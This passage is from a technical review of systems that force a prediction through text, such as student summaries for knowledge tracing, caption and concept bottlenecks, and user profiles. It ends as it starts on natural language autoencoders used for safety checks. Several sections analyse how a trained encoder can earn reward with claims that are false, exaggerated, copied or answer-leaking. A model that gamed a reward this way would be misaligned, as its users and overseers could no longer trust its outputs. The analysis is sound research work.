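When GPT-4o both wrote the summaries and predicted from them, the accuracy gap between predicting from a summary and predicting directly narrowed as the summary's token limit rose. The paper includes three summaries of one Eedi pupil, each followed by predictions for four new questions. The 128-token summary describes the pupil's strengths and weaknesses in broad terms, such as trouble with "more complex" fractions, and two of the predictions made from it are wrong. All four predictions are correct with the 256-token summary and with the 512-token summary.

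However, the longest summary is mostly a list of the kinds of question the pupil got right and wrong, down to "calculating the square of a number", with little about what connects them. This helps the decoder when a new question resembles an old one. For a teacher, the list is closer to a record of marks than to a diagnosis, so the extra accuracy may come with less of the generalising that a short length limit forces.

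GPT-4o helped more as the encoder than as the decoder, by ten points when paired with Qwen2.5-7B and by at least five with the other weaker models. This arrangement would also save a school money, because the encoder runs only once per pupil while the decoder runs once per question, so the more expensive model would run less often. Labelling each question with its topic made no significant difference.

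### Against specialised models

Berthon and van der Schaar compared their systems with nine knowledge tracing models and five cognitive diagnosis models. They describe untrained systems based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 as rivalling the best of these on all three datasets. Training the decoder on GPT-5's summaries narrowed the remaining gap in accuracy. By AUC, GPT-5 with the trained decoder ranked first on Eedi and third on the English translation of XES3G5M. This is impressive given that the decoder's only information about each pupil is a paragraph of text, although it had also learned which questions pupils find hard from thousands of real results.

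Bhattacharyya and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about language models. Their three specialised models scored between 71.8 and 72.8%, higher than every language model they tried. This is partly because they tried only small and fairly old language models, without summaries, but the amount of training data probably matters more. Their specialised models learned from 12,800 pupils, with about 120 answers to each question. For the bottleneck comparison on Eedi, the specialised models had 400 training pupils, and the whole filtered dataset contains fewer than nine answers per question, too few for a model to learn much about a question it identifies only by ID number.

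Training also seems to matter more than whether the predictor is a language model. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained the very small Llama 1B on the task, it reached 71.0%. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) converted the records of almost 40,000 Eedi pupils into text, including the full wording of the questions. They then trained models of one and three billion parameters to predict only the word "Correct" or "Incorrect" after each question. The trained models outperformed established neural knowledge tracing models and generalized much better to new pupils and new questions. However, they predict directly from the record, without producing anything a teacher could read.

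The practical case for the untrained bottleneck is strongest in a school with hardly any data. Berthon and van der Schaar used simulated students to count how many answers each system needed before it predicted well. The system based on GPT-5 needed only the student's own record of 5 to 50 answers. KaNCD and AKT, the best cognitive diagnosis and knowledge tracing models, also needed many other students' records to reach comparable accuracy. The count leaves out everything GPT-5 had already learned about arithmetic and schoolchildren from its training text, but a school doesn't have to supply that text. GPT-5 can also use the text of a question, for example that it contains a 6, whereas a model given only ID numbers has to infer similarities between questions from other students' mistakes. The experiment used only simulated students, so it is unclear whether the advantage is as large for real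 ones.

Specialised models are much cheaper to run than language models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate that making 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 pupils would cost less than $2 in total with a specialised model and between about $1,200 and $25,000 with the language models they tested. Adding a summary also makes prediction slower. In Berthon and van der Schaar's Eedi experiments, the average run took 23 minutes with a summary, 10.5 minutes with direct prompting, and 2.5 minutes with a knowledge tracing model, including the time to train it.

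### What a teacher would see

If a specialised model predicts at least as well with a fraction of the resources, the reason to use a bottleneck has to be the summary. Berthon and van der Schaar make that case with the simulated student for whom NeuralCDM produced four middling scores. A trained Gemma encoder described the same student in words. Since the student's rules are known, one can also calculate how often they give the right answer to questions with random numbers.

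| Operation | Right answers under the student's rules | NeuralCDM's score | The summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | about 64% | 0.59 | excels |
| Subtraction | about 47% | 0.53 | a weakness, especially with negative results |
| Multiplication | 81% | 0.76 | excels, but has some difficulty with 6 or 7 |
| Division | 0% | 0.23 | consistently incorrect |

A teacher who read the summary would know to practise subtractions with negative results and to look at the six times table, neither of which could be learned from the scores.

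But the summary is also wrong in places. The student has no trouble with 7, and the problem with 6 affects every operation, not just multiplication. The summary's worst mistake is listing addition as a strength, when the student forgets to carry and gets about a third of additions wrong. A teacher could at least have seen that there was a problem from NeuralCDM's score of 0.59. In this example, a teacher would benefit from having both, because the scores are a fair guide to how often the student fails at each operation and the summary is a better but patchy guide to why.

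GPT-5's summaries can be informative even when they don't diagnose the student's error. For another simulated student who forgets to carry, GPT-5 wrote that addition was mostly correct but that the student had missed 3 + 8, 8 + 12, 6 + 15 and 15 + 8. All four need carrying, but the summary doesn't mention it. A teacher would probably spot the pattern, and a decoder might too. Listing the mistakes preserves the evidence and avoids a wrong diagnosis, but the reader has to work out the cause.

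GPT-5 did all the grading, by comparing summaries with the simulated students' true rules. No teacher or other human reader took part, so it is untested whether teachers would understand the summaries correctly or choose better exercises with them than with four scores. The real pupils' rules are unknown, so the only measure of their summaries' quality is how well a decoder predicts from them.

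## Which other systems force a prediction through text, and how do their designs differ?

Researchers have also built systems in which one model writes a text and a second uses it to classify photographs and documents, answer exam questions or recommend films. Their designs differ in ways that affect what a reader can learn from the text. Some train both models, and some let the second see the original data as well as the text. Many write a new text for every prediction, whereas the language bottleneck model writes one summary per student.

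### Letting a language model choose the concepts

The text bottleneck models of Ludan and colleagues, which classify documents such as restaurant reviews, stay close to the older idea of a list of named concepts. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a language model extracts concepts such as "service" and "food quality", and the system fits a simple predictor to them. It then uses the documents with the largest errors to find more concepts, and repeats this several times. GPT-4 labels each document for each concept. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the final predictor is linear. It multiplies each label by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see exactly how much "service" contributed to a prediction. But each document needs several GPT-4 queries, which limited the tests to about 250 documents per dataset.

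Some later work avoids the list. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its own concept dimensions at several layers of a language model, but these dimensions don't come with names, so somebody has to work out what each one means.

LangCBM, the system in *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, classifies images from text descriptions. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the relevant concepts in an image, and a lightweight second stage extracts those concepts from the description and uses them to classify the image. The vision-language model learns from worked examples, optionally followed by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that LangCBM's accuracy is competitive with other concept bottlenecks, and is high after a person corrects the concepts. Because of the extraction step, a remark that doesn't match any expected concept probably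 doesn't affect the prediction.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) gives concepts as text to a frozen language model, which chooses from a shortlist of classes that an ordinary concept bottleneck supplies. This lets a user correct the system in words instead of adjusting scores.

### Redrawing a picture from its description

*De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system in which the decoder must reproduce the whole input. An encoder turns a photograph into 75 tokens of text, and a frozen image generator redraws the photograph from them. Each training step adds random noise to the photograph, and the generator uses the text to help remove it. A better description leaves a smaller error, so the encoder can learn from photographs without captions or labels. Natural language autoencoders apply the same design to a language model's activations.

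Training through words is awkward, because an encoder can't choose a slightly different word in the way that it can output a slightly larger number. The language bottleneck model gets round this by trial and error. De-Diffusion instead gives the generator a blend of words during training. Leaving out some random noise, the weight of word i in the blend is

wᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the encoder gives the word and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the encoder gives "yellow" 60% and "green" 40%. At a temperature of 2, where Wei and colleagues started, the blend is 55% yellow and 45% green. At 0.3, where they finished, it is 79% and 21%, and the noise usually pushes it further towards one word. Since a blend can change smoothly, the generator's error indicates how to adjust each word. By the end of training, the blend is close enough to single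 words for the encoder to switch to them.

Wei and colleagues tested the text by having a different image generator, Stable Diffusion, redraw 30,000 photographs from it. They compared the results with the originals using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ statistically. The distance was 6.43 with De-Diffusion's text and 8.08 with human captions. However, this measure compares whole collections, so shuffling the redrawn pictures wouldn't change it. Question answering is better evidence that each text fits its own photograph. A language model given 32 worked examples answered 66.2% of questions about the pictures correctly from De-Diffusion's text alone, compared with 63.6% from the human captions. On questions that also need outside knowledge, the scores were almost equal, at 60.6% with De-Diffusion's text and 60.1% with the captions.

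Wei and colleagues call the text a "scrambled caption". For a photo of a white dog asleep in a street, it includes "labrador", "slate footpath", "bicycle" and "milan", repeats "street" many times, and contains non-words such as "landsapiccinemageneric". Any word that helps the frozen generator draw the right sort of street is rewarded, and "milan" might help even if the photo was taken elsewhere.

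### Classifying an image from an explanation

De-Diffusion's text has to cover the whole picture, whereas the text in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) is meant to concentrate on what matters for a classification. BLIP, a captioning model, writes a sentence about an image, and a classifier then names the category, such as the species of a bird. The two models train together on the classification error, using the same blending trick.

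Training on that error alone ruins the text. In one case, the explanation of a photograph of a lynx turned into the word "when", repeated over and over. Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore added a second term to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = (classification error) − λ log p(e₀ | x).

Here x is the image, e₀ is the caption that a frozen copy of the original captioner writes for it, p(e₀ | x) is the probability that the captioner in training gives to that caption, and λ is 0.1. The added term, called explanation distillation, penalizes the captioner for losing its ability to write ordinary captions. With this penalty, the explanations stayed fluent and became more specific, as when "cat" became "furry feline" for the lynx.

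The system identified 81.0% of birds from 200 species, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary classifier built from BLIP. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it scored 67.8% and the ordinary classifier scored 65.2%. The system's classifier also receives the image, so these figures don't measure how well the text works as a bottleneck. The version with the ruined text still scored 66.6% on ImageNet. When the classifier received only the explanation, accuracy fell to 18.3%. That is unsurprising if many explanations are like the lynx's, which mentions nothing that distinguishes a lynx from a house cat.

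Yamaguchi and Nishida also replaced the bird explanations with random words. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, and they conclude that the prediction largely depends on the explanation. It clearly depends on the explanation to some extent, but random guessing among 200 species would score about 0.5%, so the classifier must have got a great deal from the image. Someone reading one of these explanations can't tell how much it contributed to the prediction and how much the image did.

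With a better captioner, the extra image path adds little accuracy. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced BLIP with LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, ImageNet accuracy was 73.7% from the text alone and 74.4% with the image as well.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, gave the classifier only text. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions of each image, and a program replaces any class name or broader category name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". The classifier then learns to predict the category from these captions. It scored 73.9% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the 200 bird species. On 102 kinds of flower it scored 84.2%, while most concept bottlenecks that use image features score over 94%, so some differences between flowers seem hard to put into words, at least for this captioner.

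Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage by construction. The classifier can't alter the captions and has no access to the picture. But the captioner may itself recognise a species and list features that such birds usually have, including some that the photograph doesn't show. Removing the species name from the captions wouldn't prevent that.

### Answering a question from the reasoning alone

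A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can usually still see the question, so it can answer from that and ignore its own reasoning. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* removes this option. The model reads a question, writes up to 150 tokens of reasoning, and then has to answer with the question taken away. The same model does both jobs, and training changes it in both. The reward for a piece of reasoning r is

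R = ln p(answer | r) − ln p₀(answer | r₀),

where p is the trained model's probability for the correct answer, and p₀ and r₀ are the probability and the reasoning from a frozen copy of the original model. Reasoning earns a reward if it makes the correct answer more likely than the untrained model's reasoning did.

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. A version that could still see the question reached 63.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two versions scored 55.5% and 68.7% respectively, and on a set of science questions there was no gap. On adding fifteen numbers, accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. Before training, the model listed the numbers and wrote a wrong total, but afterwards it added them one at a time.

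The researchers also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting parts of it. Averaged over five sets of questions, this lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points more for the model that could not see the question than for the model that could. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a model that can see the question can still use it to answer.

### Profiles that stand in for a person

Recommender systems usually represent each customer as a long list of numbers, but some use a written profile instead. These profiles are the most similar to the student summaries, because in both cases one text about a person has to support predictions about what that person will do next.

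*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Gemini model to summarise a person's last 50 activities, such as films watched or places visited. A larger, frozen Gemini model then picked the person's next activity from four options, using only the summary. Training rewarded the small model when the larger model picked correctly, with a bonus for short summaries. The frozen model did 12.4% better with these summaries than with the full list of activities, and the summaries were about a quarter as long.

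That comparison favors the summaries, because the frozen model wasn't trained to use the full list. When Wu and colleagues trained the larger model on the same task, it reached 94% accuracy. But it was useless at everything else, while the summaries also helped with 16 of 19 tasks and datasets that the encoder hadn't trained on. The frozen model's accuracy at naming the city a person visited most rose from 77% with untrained summaries to 90% with trained ones, but its accuracy at guessing a person's age fell from 27% to 25%.

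*End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder and a decoder in turns. The encoder writes a profile from four films and the user's reviews of them. The decoder turns the profile and the descriptions of about 10,500 films into lists of numbers, then ranks the films by how well they match the profile. The table shows how often the film the user chose next was in the top 20 when Llama 3 8B was the encoder.

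| What Gao and colleagues trained | Next film in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4% |
| Encoder only | 7.6% |
| Decoder only | 9.4% |
| Both | 9.7% |
| Decoder only, reading the raw history instead of a profile | 10.1% |

Predictions from the profile were nearly as good as those from the raw history, and most of the gain came from training the decoder. Training the encoder helped more for books, where the encoder was smaller. Longer profiles also helped. The trained system's figure was 9.7% with a limit of 512 tokens, but only 6.0% with a limit of 64.

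Training both halves could produce a private code, so Gao and colleagues checked whether people could still use the profiles. Participants read a profile and guessed which of two films the user watched next. They were right 58.9% of the time with trained profiles and 54.7% with untrained ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Training evidently hadn't made the profiles useless to people, but the profiles didn't help much, since random guessing would score 50% and the raw list of films gave 57.1%.

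More recent work has tried to make profiles useful for more than one task. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, at the social media company Snap, reward a profile in two ways. A frozen model reads the profile and ranks one of the user's later activities among eight from other people. The model then reads the activity and ranks the user's profile among eight other profiles. Each ranking earns

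1 / log₂(rank + 1),

which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. Ju and colleagues argue that the first test alone would tolerate generic profiles that fit many people, and the second alone would tolerate profiles that are distinctive but uninformative. They also penalise excessive length, because an encoder with this kind of reward soon learns to pad profiles with broad statements that make almost any activity look plausible. On six personalisation tasks, the profiles matched or beat those from earlier methods that needed labelled examples of each task.

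### The designs side by side

The table compares the systems on four choices. It includes the language bottleneck model in the form of its main training run.

| System | Decoder | Form of the text | One text serves | Path around the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text bottleneck models | Trained | Labels for a list of concepts | One prediction | No |
| LangCBM | Light extractor and classifier | Descriptions of concepts | One prediction | None described |
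| Chat-CBM | Frozen | Concepts in words | One prediction | A shortlist of classes |
| De-Diffusion | Frozen | Free text | One image, any question | No |
| Explanation bottleneck models | Trained | Free text | One prediction | Yes, the image (except in the text-only version) |
| Caption bottleneck models | Trained | Free text without class names | One prediction | No |
| Markovian transformers | Trained, same model as the encoder | Free text | One question | No |
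| Wu and colleagues' summaries | Frozen | Free text | One person | No |
| Gao and colleagues' profiles | Trained | Free text | One person | No |
| Ju and colleagues' profiles | Frozen during the encoder's training | Free text | One person | No |
| Language bottleneck model | Frozen | Free text | One student | No |

### When the text can simply state the answer

What one text serves, listed in its own column of the table, greatly affects what the text has to contain. Suppose an encoder receives Nora's forty answers and the new question, 52 − 38, and has to write a text from which a decoder will predict her result. If it writes "Nora will get this wrong", the decoder will output "No". If she does get it wrong, the text is sufficient and true. The decoder also depends on the text's only claim and reads it in its ordinary sense. But the text gives her teacher no reason for the prediction.

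The encoder in this example computes S = f(X, q), where q is the question, so it can make the prediction itself and write it in S for the decoder to copy. A tight word limit doesn't prevent this, because an answer can be very short. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, and a category's name is usually a word or two. When Wei and colleagues cut De-Diffusion's text to five tokens, a language model could still choose the right class out of five 97.8% of the time. Cagliyan and colleagues' censoring does stop the encoder from using the name, but it requires a list of every forbidden word in advance.

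Markovian transformers rely instead on the difficulty of the question. The researchers argue that a model can't solve a hard problem while it is still reading it, so it has to use the text for its working. This is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but the working can end with the total, which the decoder then only has to copy. On easier questions, the model may have the answer before it writes anything. The researchers accept that it could then write a justification for that answer, and they claim only that the text is enough to predict the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

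An encoder that writes its summary before it knows the questions computes S = f(X), so the same text has to serve all of them. The questions for simulated students came from a pool of 5,000, so a list of a student's results would need 5,000 bits, one for each right or wrong answer. Even if the encoder could put any of 250,000 tokens in each of the summary's 128 places, without having to write English, the summary could hold only 128 × log₂ 250,000, or about 2,300 bits. The encoder has to generalise because the full list doesn't fit.

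This protection depends on the variety of the questions as well as the order of events. Gao and colleagues' decoder ranks the same films for everyone, and each profile has to predict only one choice, so an encoder could do well by guessing the next film and describing it as the user's taste. Wu and colleagues' encoder could do the same during training, since its reward always came from the same kind of question. Their tests on other tasks are useful because a guess at somebody's next destination would reveal little about which city that person had visited most.

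## Does a summary that predicts well have to be true?

An encoder that has to prepare for many questions must generalise from Nora's forty answers, but a generalisation can predict well and still be false. Berthon and van der Schaar argue that training guards against this, because it penalises summaries that don't predict well. If the encoder wrote that Nora can't multiply, the decoder would predict that she gets every multiplication question wrong. She would get them right, so training would make that summary less likely. An explanation that a model writes next to its answer isn't tested this way. In the first version of their paper, they conclude that the design ensures "the summary contains accurate information".

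Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about mental health in *TimeSRL*. Their model describes 14 days of phone and wearable data in words, then predicts an anxiety or depression score from the description alone. In one example, the true anxiety score was 1. The untrained model took long stretches at home and one night of very little sleep as signs of anxiety, and predicted 6. The trained model described that night as an isolated disruption and predicted 1. So rewarding accurate predictions can lead to a fairer description. But a score from 0 to 6 holds less than three bits of information, and the trained summary was about 1,500 words long, so much of it could probably have been different without changing the score. Fan and colleagues warn that a readable summary isn't guaranteed to be faithful, and they examined only a few summaries closely.

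### Claims that no question tests

A summary affects the reward only through the decoder's predictions. Suppose Nora's summary includes the false claim that she mixes up numerators and denominators, and the question pool contains no fractions. The claim changes no predictions, so it doesn't lower the reward, but her teacher might spend a week on fractions because of it.

Predictions about the simulated students have similar blind spots. A student who hasn't mastered multiplication gets every multiplication wrong, so adding "especially with sevens" to the summary doesn't change the predictions, whether or not the student has that misconception. When Berthon and van der Schaar had GPT-5 grade the summaries, they therefore told it not to expect any mention of misconceptions about skills the student lacks altogether.

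Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaxIM* that a summariser rewarded only for prediction can invent plausible text, as long as the predictions are right. They add that rewarding a summary for how well a model can reconstruct the record from it doesn't solve the problem, because a false sentence among several true ones needn't make the reconstruction worse. The language bottleneck model's general reward formula, which includes accuracy on past answers, has the same weakness.

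### Different claims, same predictions

Suppose Nora's class multiplies only numbers from 1 to 9. "Fails with 9" and "fails with numbers above 8" then lead to the same prediction for every question, and differ only once a larger number appears. In symbols, if

g(q, S₁) = g(q, S₂) for every question q in the pool,

then the summaries S₁ and S₂ earn the same reward, whichever of them is true.

In Berthon and van der Schaar's simulation, multiplications use numbers up to 10. About 17% of them contain a 10 but no 9, and these would separate the two claims. But the simulation can't separate some other pairs of claims. For example, students with one misconception fail whenever a number is above 10, and such numbers appear only in additions and subtractions. A summary saying that a student fails only additions and subtractions with numbers above 10 would lose no reward, but a teacher who believed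 it wouldn't expect the student to fail 12 × 3.

The reward can also be the same for a correct claim and an exaggeration, because the decoder answers only "Yes" or "No". The simulated student with four middling NeuralCDM scores gets about 64% of additions right, but the trained encoder wrote that this student excels at addition. The decoder therefore answers "Yes" to every addition and is right about 64% of the time. Stating the true figure would not improve the predictions, since "Yes" is still the best guess for each addition unless the encoder detects that the student forgets to carry. Calling each of the four operations a strength or a weakness would be enough to predict about 75% of this student's answers.

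Freezing the decoder doesn't prevent any of this. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that first identify concepts and then apply a fixed rule to them. One such system has to determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It can reach perfect accuracy by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. For example, it reads 3 and 8 as 1 and 0, and correctly concludes that the sum is odd. A driving system can likewise confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car has to stop for both, and the mistake shows only when the difference matters.

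*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that such a system cannot escape this kind of shortcut through ordinary training, but one labelled image of each digit is enough to show which reading is right. Private codes aside, an encoder that already writes ordinary English is unlikely to rename all its concepts this way. The more realistic danger is a slightly wrong rule, such as "above 8" for "9".

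### Errors too rare to affect the reward much

The rule about nines that the encoder picked up for one simulated student would change about one prediction in 20, which is worth 0.05 of reward. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.8 over 20 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09.

If two summaries were tested on different questions, chance could therefore easily affect the difference in reward more than the rule does. Testing all of a student's summaries on the same questions, as in the worked example of GRPO, removes some of this noise. But suppose other differences in wording lead the two summaries to different predictions on four more questions. If each summary is equally likely to be right on those, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of √4 / 20 = 0.10, which is still twice what the rule adds to the reward.

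Training on many students partly solves this problem. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so over 100 comparisons it falls from 0.10 to 0.01. An advantage of 0.05 is then easy to detect. The students don't need to share a misconception, because the encoder can learn a general habit, such as checking whether the wrong answers have a number in common.

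An encoder can improve predictions on average while still making many false claims. Suppose the encoder is right 60% of the time when it attributes a student's mistakes to sevens. A true claim adds about as many correct predictions as a false one removes, so making this claim improves predictions on average. Training therefore encourages it, even though 40% of these students get a false diagnosis.

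Averaging over more students does not help with claims that no question in the pool can test, or with pairs of claims that predict the same answers. In both cases, the difference in reward is zero for every student, so the average is also zero.

### What GPT-5 found when it graded the summaries

Berthon and van der Schaar had GPT-5 compare the summaries of 200 simulated students with the students' true rules, without telling it which model had written each summary. GPT-5 scored each misconception 2 if the summary stated it clearly, 1 if the summary hinted at it and 0 if it was missing. It also listed any misconceptions in the summary that the student didn't have, marked whether each operation was described correctly, and rated the summary's overall match, specificity and confidence.

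As training went on, the summaries described mastery of the operations better, matched the true rules better overall, and became more specific and better calibrated. But the detection of real misconceptions did not change significantly, and neither did the number of invented ones. This may be because the reward for spotting a misconception was weak, or because each record contained few relevant mistakes.

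Accuracy still rose by eight or nine points for students with two or more misconceptions. Berthon and van der Schaar compare these gains with GPT-4o's accuracy and suggest that the encoder improved especially at handling complex students. But accuracy also rose by seven points for the 22 students with no misconceptions, so much of the improvement probably came from describing the operations better.

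Among the untrained encoders, GPT-5 was best at finding misconceptions and at not inventing them. Gemma's summaries were more specific than Qwen's, but both families tended to be more overconfident than the GPT models. The table shows the grades for summaries of the student whose missed additions GPT-5 listed. This student has mastered all four operations but forgets to carry, always rounds division down, and fails with negative numbers and multiplication by 7.

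| Encoder | Operations described correctly (of 4) | Points for misconceptions (of 8) | Invented misconceptions | Overall (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these grades are hard to defend. GPT-4o wrote that the student consistently gets additions and multiplications right, and received full marks for both. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the student is strong in both "with occasional errors", which is closer to the truth, and received no marks for either. GPT-5 also gave its own summary the top mark for the rounding misconception, although the summary mentions only trouble with divisions that don't come out whole. That isn't the same rule, because a student who rounds down still gets 9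 ÷ 4 right (2.25 rounds to 2 anyway).

The count of invented misconceptions also misses some falsehoods. Qwen2.5-7B has a count of zero, but its summary lists 5 × 7 among the student's correct answers, even though the student gets every problem with a 7 wrong.

Such errors may partly cancel out over 200 students, but they also make it harder to detect a real change during training. GPT-5 may also give higher grades to summaries in its own style, even when it isn't told who wrote them. A second judge from another company and a sample of human grades would help show how much this matters.

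Real pupils would be harder to summarise and grade than the simulated students, who never slip and whose misconceptions all come from a list of six kinds. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested whether language models could identify which of 55 misconceptions caused a mistake, and the best result was 54.5%. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes but the worst at diagnosing them, scoring at most 25.5%. So a model that can tell whether Nora will go wrong may still be bad at explaining why.

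### Asking better questions

When several claims predict the same answers, one remedy is to find a question on which their predictions differ. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) does this for algebra. A language model receives a problem that a student got wrong, along with several misconceptions that could explain the wrong answer. It proposes a similar problem with new numbers, and a program checks whether the misconceptions now lead to different answers.

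A right-or-wrong result can at best halve the list of possible misconceptions, so choosing among 55 takes at least six questions (log₂ 55 ≈ 5.8), even if the pupil makes no careless mistakes. Recording what the pupil wrote, such as Nora's 26 for 52 − 38, would be more informative.

A pupil can also get the right answer by a wrong method, as Nora does with 58 − 32. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 responses from Eedi in which pupils briefly explained their answers. In 1.6% of them, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. This rate is low, but each wrong option in these questions corresponds to a particular misconception. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) cites a rule that nobody should be able to answer a diagnostic question correctly while holding a key misconception. Ordinary worksheets needn't follow this rule, so flawed reasoning probably goes unnoticed more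 often on them.

Berthon and van der Schaar mention choosing the most informative questions as future work. This would be easy with simulated students, since the program can answer any question, but somebody would have to go back and ask the pupils in the Eedi records.

### Length limits and rewards for truth

A strict length limit discourages useless false sentences, because they take up space that useful ones could fill. But it also discourages useless true sentences, and it favours "excels at addition" over a longer and more accurate account. Pushing for brevity can also remove information that the decoder needs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training a model to summarise partly finished reasoning. A length penalty shortened the typical summary from 419 tokens to 139, but accuracy fell sharply.

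Another option is to reward truth directly. Researchers could do this with simulated students, whose rules they know. For real pupils they would have to compare the summary with the record instead. Jeong and colleagues did something similar for a model that keeps running notes on a conversation. Their consistency reward is

r = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log q(zᵢ | earlier tokens, record) − log q(zᵢ | earlier tokens) ],

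where zᵢ is the i-th of the n tokens in the notes, q is the probability that a separately trained model gives to it, and "record" stands for the previous notes and the latest exchange. A claim that the record supports becomes more probable once the model sees the record, so it scores above zero. An invented claim doesn't, so it lowers the average.

GPT-4.1 then compared each claim in the final notes with the conversation. It classified 11.0% as fabricated or distorted before training and 7.0% after training on the task's own reward. Adding a reward for predicting the user's state lowered this to 6.5%, and adding the consistency reward as well lowered it to 4.3%.

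The fall from 11.0% to 7.0% is weak evidence for Berthon and van der Schaar's argument, because the task's own reward was another model's rating of how accurately the notes described the user. Even that rating was a poor measure of truth. MemAgent, an earlier method, scored 8.98 out of 10 and the full new method scored 9.00, but 9.4% of MemAgent's claims were fabricated or distorted, compared with 4.3% of the new method's.

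Jeong and colleagues' other task supports the argument better. The model took notes on scientific papers, and the basic reward depended on how well a frozen model could answer multiple-choice questions from the notes alone. Fabricated or distorted claims made up 0.5% of the notes before training and 0.65% after, so rewarding correct answers led to hardly any invention. The full method did no better, at 1.1%. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) reports a similar result in content moderation, where one model summarises a post and another decides whether it breaks the rules. A reward for correct decisions and a penalty for drift were enough to keep the summaries faithful without a separate reward for faithfulness.

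In both cases, the source already contains the facts the summary needs. A pupil's misconception isn't written in the record, so the encoder has to infer it and can more easily make a wrong claim that predicts well.

Rewards for supported claims can also encourage copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied models that answer questions from source documents. Copied sentences rarely failed the check for support, so answers that copied more earned higher rewards. GRPO makes this worse by rewarding every sentence in a high-scoring answer, including copied or empty ones. An encoder trained with this kind of reward could simply list which questions Nora got right and wrong.

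Checking claims against the record is still worthwhile, and a simple program could have caught Qwen2.5-7B's mistake about 5 × 7. But if a pupil has never multiplied by anything larger than 9, the record supports "fails with 9" and "fails with numbers above 8" equally well. The most accurate summary would mention both possibilities, but doing so does not increase the reward if all the questions also stop at 9.

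## How can a model's internal state be passed through text?

A program can check a summary of Nora against her worksheet because both are readable, but it can't check a description of an activation this way because an activation is only a list of numbers. Natural language autoencoders put activations into words and test each description by rebuilding the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, after Anthropic had used it in pre-release safety checks of Claude models.

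Tools for reading a model's activations are increasingly needed because models are getting better at working things out without writing them down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Older tools depend more on people than natural language autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned components, but a person then has to work out what each component means. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation in words, but researchers have to train it on questions whose answers they already know. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers because its training target is the activation itself.

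### From numbers to words and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, is the one under study and stays frozen. The researchers feed it text and record its activations at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model in most of their experiments.

The encoder is a language model called the verbalizer. A language model normally starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token of its input. The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe an activation, and in place of one token's numbers in that prompt, they insert the activation itself, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. It is not given the text that the target model was processing.

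The decoder, called the reconstructor, has only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, then estimates the original activation by multiplying its own activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector.

Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the estimate. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

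L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − ĥ‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

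Suppose there were only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.8² = 0.64 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4), each squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, so the FVE is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and predicting the average for both would score 0. Reproducing only the shared 0.6 doesn't raise the FVE above 0, because the average already includes it.

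### Training the pair

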